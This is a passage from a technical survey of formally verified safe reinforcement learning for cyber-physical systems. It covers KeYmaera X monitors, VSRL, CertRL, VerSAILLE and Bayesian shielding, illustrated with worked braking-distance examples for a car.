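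The accurate model must also stay accurate. If a car rules out the wet-road model on dry asphalt and then reaches a wet patch, it no longer has the model it needs. Restoring the set of models between subtasks helps only if the system detects that the situation has changed.

The learner also needs at least one action that is safe under every feasible model. Suppose the car starts 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Under the dry-road model, braking stops the car in 40 metres, so it is permitted. Under the wet-road model, stopping takes 50 metres, so that model's controller monitor rejects even braking. The learner then has no permitted action, although the car could still stop if the road were dry. Adding candidate models makes it more likely that one is accurate, but it also makes such deadlocks more likely.

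### From simulation to verified code

The 2019 simulations used a conservative discretization of the proved models, and Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C output into Python. An error in either step could mean that the proofs don't hold for the program. They say that a verified compilation pipeline, VeriPhy, can remove this uncertainty.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a pipeline that takes a model proved in KeYmaera X and generates a program that checks the commands of an untrusted controller. The program stores each number as an interval that contains the true value, so a comparison can come out true, false or unknown. If the check on a command returns anything but true, the program uses a proved fallback action. A verified compiler then turns the program into machine code, which Bohrer and colleagues ran on a commodity ground robot.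 Users must still trust the sensor drivers, the arithmetic solvers and some definitions that the team translated by hand between two provers.

VeriPhy resolves the objection about translation, but Fulton and Platzer did not use it in their simulations. In 2018 they listed connecting learning guarantees to it as future work. The published pipeline also handles only one model. If observations contradict that model, the generated program leaves its control loop and returns control to unverified code, whereas µ-learning would remove the model and continue with the others.

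Combining the two would require another compromise. Bohrer and colleagues found that requiring exact agreement with the equations was too strict for real sensors, so their monitors check the looser conditions that the safety proof needs. For the wet-road model, such a monitor might check little more than whether the gap exceeds the braking distance. After a second of braking on the dry road, the gap is 57.5 metres and the wet-road braking distance from 15 metres per second is about 28 metres, so the monitor would return true. The car would stay safe, but µ-learning would keep the wet-road model and still forbid acceleration at 75 metres.

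## Which assumptions later work removed, 2019–2026

In their 2018 overview, Fulton and Platzer listed the gaps that later work should fill: perception, guarantees that hold when the model is inaccurate, continuous states and actions, and computer-checked proofs about the learning itself.

In April 2019, Fulton, by then at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, gave an invited talk on these problems, *End-to-End Verification of Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*. Later that year, in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) traced the difficulties to three assumptions behind most safety proofs: that the system has the correct location of every relevant object, that the designer has a model of every decision the vehicle and the other agents might make, and that the equations predict the effects of those decisions accurately enough.

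### Learning from images

A real car has to work out the position of an obstacle from camera images, radar or lidar. Fulton and colleagues began with FOSSIL, a system that finds objects by comparing parts of an image with stored templates. They tried it on the Atari game *Road Runner*, in which the bird must avoid a car and a coyote while collecting seed. The monitor needs the positions of the car and the coyote but not of the seed, which matters only for the reward. The learner still receives the whole image, so it can learn about the seed from that.

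Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the templates with a neural network that detects objects. Their method, VSRL, needs only one picture of each dangerous object and one background image. A program pastes the objects onto the background at different positions and angles, and the detector trains on the results before the learner takes any action. Whenever the learner proposes an action, the detector extracts the objects' positions from the current image, and a controller monitor from KeYmaera X checks the action against them. If the monitor rejects the action, VSRL picks one of the permitted actions at random.

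JSC restricts the learner to permitted actions, whereas VSRL lets it propose any action and changes the effect of unsafe ones. In effect, the learner trains in a different environment that has no unsafe actions. Hunt and colleagues chose this design because a learner restricted to permitted actions no longer samples from its learned policy, which may interfere with training. They prove that the best policy in the altered environment gets as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. The printed proof covers only finite sets of actions because it averages over the permitted actions by dividing by their number.

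The experiments compared VSRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks. The figures are medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | PPO: final reward | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: final reward | VSRL: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10 | 14,108 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
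| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

The cleaning task gives the learner an incentive to cheat, because hitting an obstacle replaces it with new messes that the learner earns reward for cleaning up. VSRL never hit an obstacle, although neither method learned to do the last two tasks well.

The images in these tasks are simple drawings, so a detector trained on one picture per object can easily find the objects. Separate sensors supplied the speed and heading. The results show that the monitors can work from a detector's output, but they are weak evidence of how often a detector would fail on a real road.

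The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position. Hunt and colleagues call this assumption strong, because nobody has a method for verifying it and detectors can fail in other ways. If a detector misses a pedestrian, for example, the monitor has no position to check. A 2020 preprint of their paper had described the assumptions about vision as "weak". The result about the best policy does not need the detector to be accurate, but only because it defines "safe" as "accepted by the monitor". With a bad detector, the learner may find the best policy among those that the monitor wrongly accepts.

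The printed safety proof requires more than a bound on the error, because the *detected* positions must also move as the equations predict. Take the stopping car at 20 metres per second with B = 5, and let the detector be wrong by up to 1 metre. To allow for this error, the monitor requires a detected gap of more than 41 metres instead of 40. Suppose the true gap is 41.2 metres and the detector gets it right. The car brakes for a second and is then 23.7 metres from the obstacle, moving at 15 metres per second. If the detector now reads half a metre short, it reports 23.2 metres. The monitor requires more than 23.5, so it rejects even braking, although the car needs only 22.5 metres to stop. Braking is still safe, since the extra metre covers the error, but VSRL has no permitted action. Hunt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a safe action is always available.

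VSRL also drops JSC's model monitor, so it cannot detect when the equations are wrong. Hunt and colleagues assume an accurate model and leave learning or repairing one to future work.

### Proofs about the learning algorithm

All of these safety proofs treat the learner as a black box, so they don't show whether it learns. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer suggested addressing this by starting from existing computer-checked proofs about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

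CertRL, a 2021 project Fulton co-wrote, used the prover Coq to check that two textbook algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, converge. Value iteration starts with a guess at the long-run reward obtainable from each state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future reward, using the current guesses to estimate future reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, each pass shrinks the largest error by at least 10%, so the guesses approach the true values. Policy iteration alternates between calculating a policy's long-run reward and improving the policy.

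Both algorithms require the next-state probabilities in advance. A car that learns by trial and error does not have them, so a proof about Q-learning or a deep network would need further steps. Convergence concerns reward, and the car's safety still depends on the monitors.

### Checking a trained network in advance

Monitors must run the whole time the car is driving, and they need a safe fallback. VerSAILLE (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) checks a trained neural network before deployment. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) explain the method and apply it to highway driving.

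The safety proof already supplies a loop invariant, and ModelPlex supplies a controller monitor. VerSAILLE asks whether the network's output passes the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant:

invariant(state) → monitor(state, network(state))

For the stopping car, this means the network must never select acceleration when the gap is larger than the braking distance but too small to accelerate safely. If the formula holds for every gap and speed, the original safety proof covers the network for a trip of any length, without an onboard monitor. The method also suits continuous actions, for which it can be hard to pick a replacement at runtime. Most tools for verifying neural networks can't handle the formula, because braking distances contain squared speeds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore built NCubeV, which accepts polynomials and can list all the regions in which a network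 breaks the rule.

Prebet and colleagues first verified a model of two cars in a single lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any time, so the model handles the assumption about other agents by allowing for their worst behaviour. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its braking strength may vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car, with guaranteed braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 50 metres to stop, while the front car, which might brake at 5, needs 40. Even if the rear car is already braking, it therefore needs a gap of 10 metres plus a car's length.

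They then trained a network to brake, idle or accelerate in a widely used highway simulator. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions in which the network chose an action the monitor forbids. Starting the simulator from sample points in those regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop, all of which braking would have prevented.

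For a second network, they made emergency stops common in training and started most runs from states in which a crash was avoidable. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front. The verifier still found 11,059 bad regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. This is about as direct a demonstration as one could want of Fulton and Platzer's argument that testing is not enough. (The two networks' totals aren't directly comparable, because the second check also covered traffic with up to five cars.)

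VerSAILLE showed exactly where the two highway networks fail, instead of proving either one safe. Runtime checks could then make up for the failures. In 1,000 runs behind a braking car, the first network crashed 99.6% of the time on its own. It never crashed when a monitor replaced its unsafe actions or when JSC restricted its choice of actions, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5 in both cases.

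This test used a modified version of the 2018 JSC. The simulator departed from the proved model so often that the model monitor would have switched off the protection in most states. Prebet and colleagues replaced the monitor with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant, and they had to loosen that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

Prebet and colleagues call this mismatch the model-to-simulation gap. In the simulator's default setting, for example, "brake" lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 responds to "brake" by speeding up to 15. The simulator also calculates motion in discrete time steps. In 181 of the second network's crash cases in ordinary traffic, the simulated car hit the one in front even when it braked as the proof requires, but these crashes disappeared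 with finer time steps. They treated their model as correct because the written specification supported it, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong.

### Physics that the designer does not know

When observations contradicted the model, Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method rewarded the learner for returning to states where the model's predictions held. A year later, Fulton and colleagues called this "not a particularly principled approach". They had also tested a popular alternative in FOSSIL, penalizing the learner each time the monitor rejected one of its actions, in the hope that it would stop proposing them. The penalty lowered performance and did not steer the learner away from unsafe states.

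They had more success with FOSSIL+, a version that is given its available actions and learns what they do. Its restrictions were much better than those based on the designers' assumptions. They describe these experiments as exploratory and conclude that a system should work out why its predictions failed, build a corrected model, and generate new control software along with its proof. µ-learning does some of this, but only with candidates generated beforehand.

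Feng and colleagues leave the unknown quantity in the equations as a symbol. The safety proof then holds for every value within certain bounds, and the car tightens the bounds as it drives. An expert writes the model, the bounds and the rules for updating them, and has to prove that each rule is sound. The proofs happen at design time, so the car only does arithmetic.

The car whose brakes deliver 4.5 metres per second squared shows the difference from µ-learning. With candidates at 4 and 5, the first second of braking ruled out both and left the set empty. In a second version of the example, the designer knows only that the brakes deliver at least 4, and the car measures its deceleration with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2. Subtracting 0.95 from a single reading gives a lower bound with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. A reading of 4.5 gives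 a bound of only 3.55, which the car ignores because it is below the known minimum of 4. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the amount subtracted to 0.19. If they average 4.5, the bound rises to 4.31, and the braking distance that the shield allows for at 20 metres per second falls from 50 metres to 46.4.

Every such update uses up part of the total probability of failure that the designer accepts, for example one in a million for the whole run. When none is left, the bounds stop changing, but the car may keep driving and learning. Feng and colleagues prove that if the run starts in a safe state with correct bounds, the whole run is safe with at least the promised probability.

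The learner must decide how to allocate the budget and how much weight to give each reading before it sees the readings. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only those that make the brakes look best, and the shield would then overestimate the brakes. For the same reason, the car may not reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

The framework also handles quantities that vary from place to place. In one example, a train runs on a track of unknown slope. The designer knows upper and lower limits on the slope's effect on the train, and how quickly that effect can change along the track. The shield starts from the upper limit and tightens it using readings. If the effect changes by at most 0.01 per metre and was 0.3 ten metres back, it is at most 0.4 here, before allowing for measurement error. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but brings in more distant, less relevant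 ones, so the learner has to balance noise against relevance.

Unlike in µ-learning, the designer doesn't have to guess the right value in advance, and a single noisy reading can't rule out the true value. Deadlocks between candidate models also disappear, because the expert must prove that every state satisfying the invariant has an available action, and tightening a bound must never make a safe state count as unsafe. However, the theorem covers only runs that start in a state satisfying the invariant. For example, it does not cover a car that starts 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second if its brakes are known only to deliver at least 4 metres per second squared.

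The guarantee is weaker than µ-learning's in one respect, because µ-learning ensures safety with certainty if its assumptions hold. Feng and colleagues still assume that the equations have the right form, that the measurement errors are independent and follow the stated distribution, and that the controller knows the car's position and speed exactly. Their shielding algorithm has no model monitor that could detect a mistake in the equations.

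Changes in the road also remain a problem. A bound on a fixed quantity can only tighten, so a bound on grip that the car learned on dry asphalt still applies when it reaches a wet patch. Modeling grip as varying along the road would help if it changed gradually. But grip changes almost instantly at the edge of a sheet of ice, and allowing for that everywhere would make the car very cautious again.

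Fulton co-wrote neither of the 2025 papers, having moved on to language models and code generation at Amazon and IBM.
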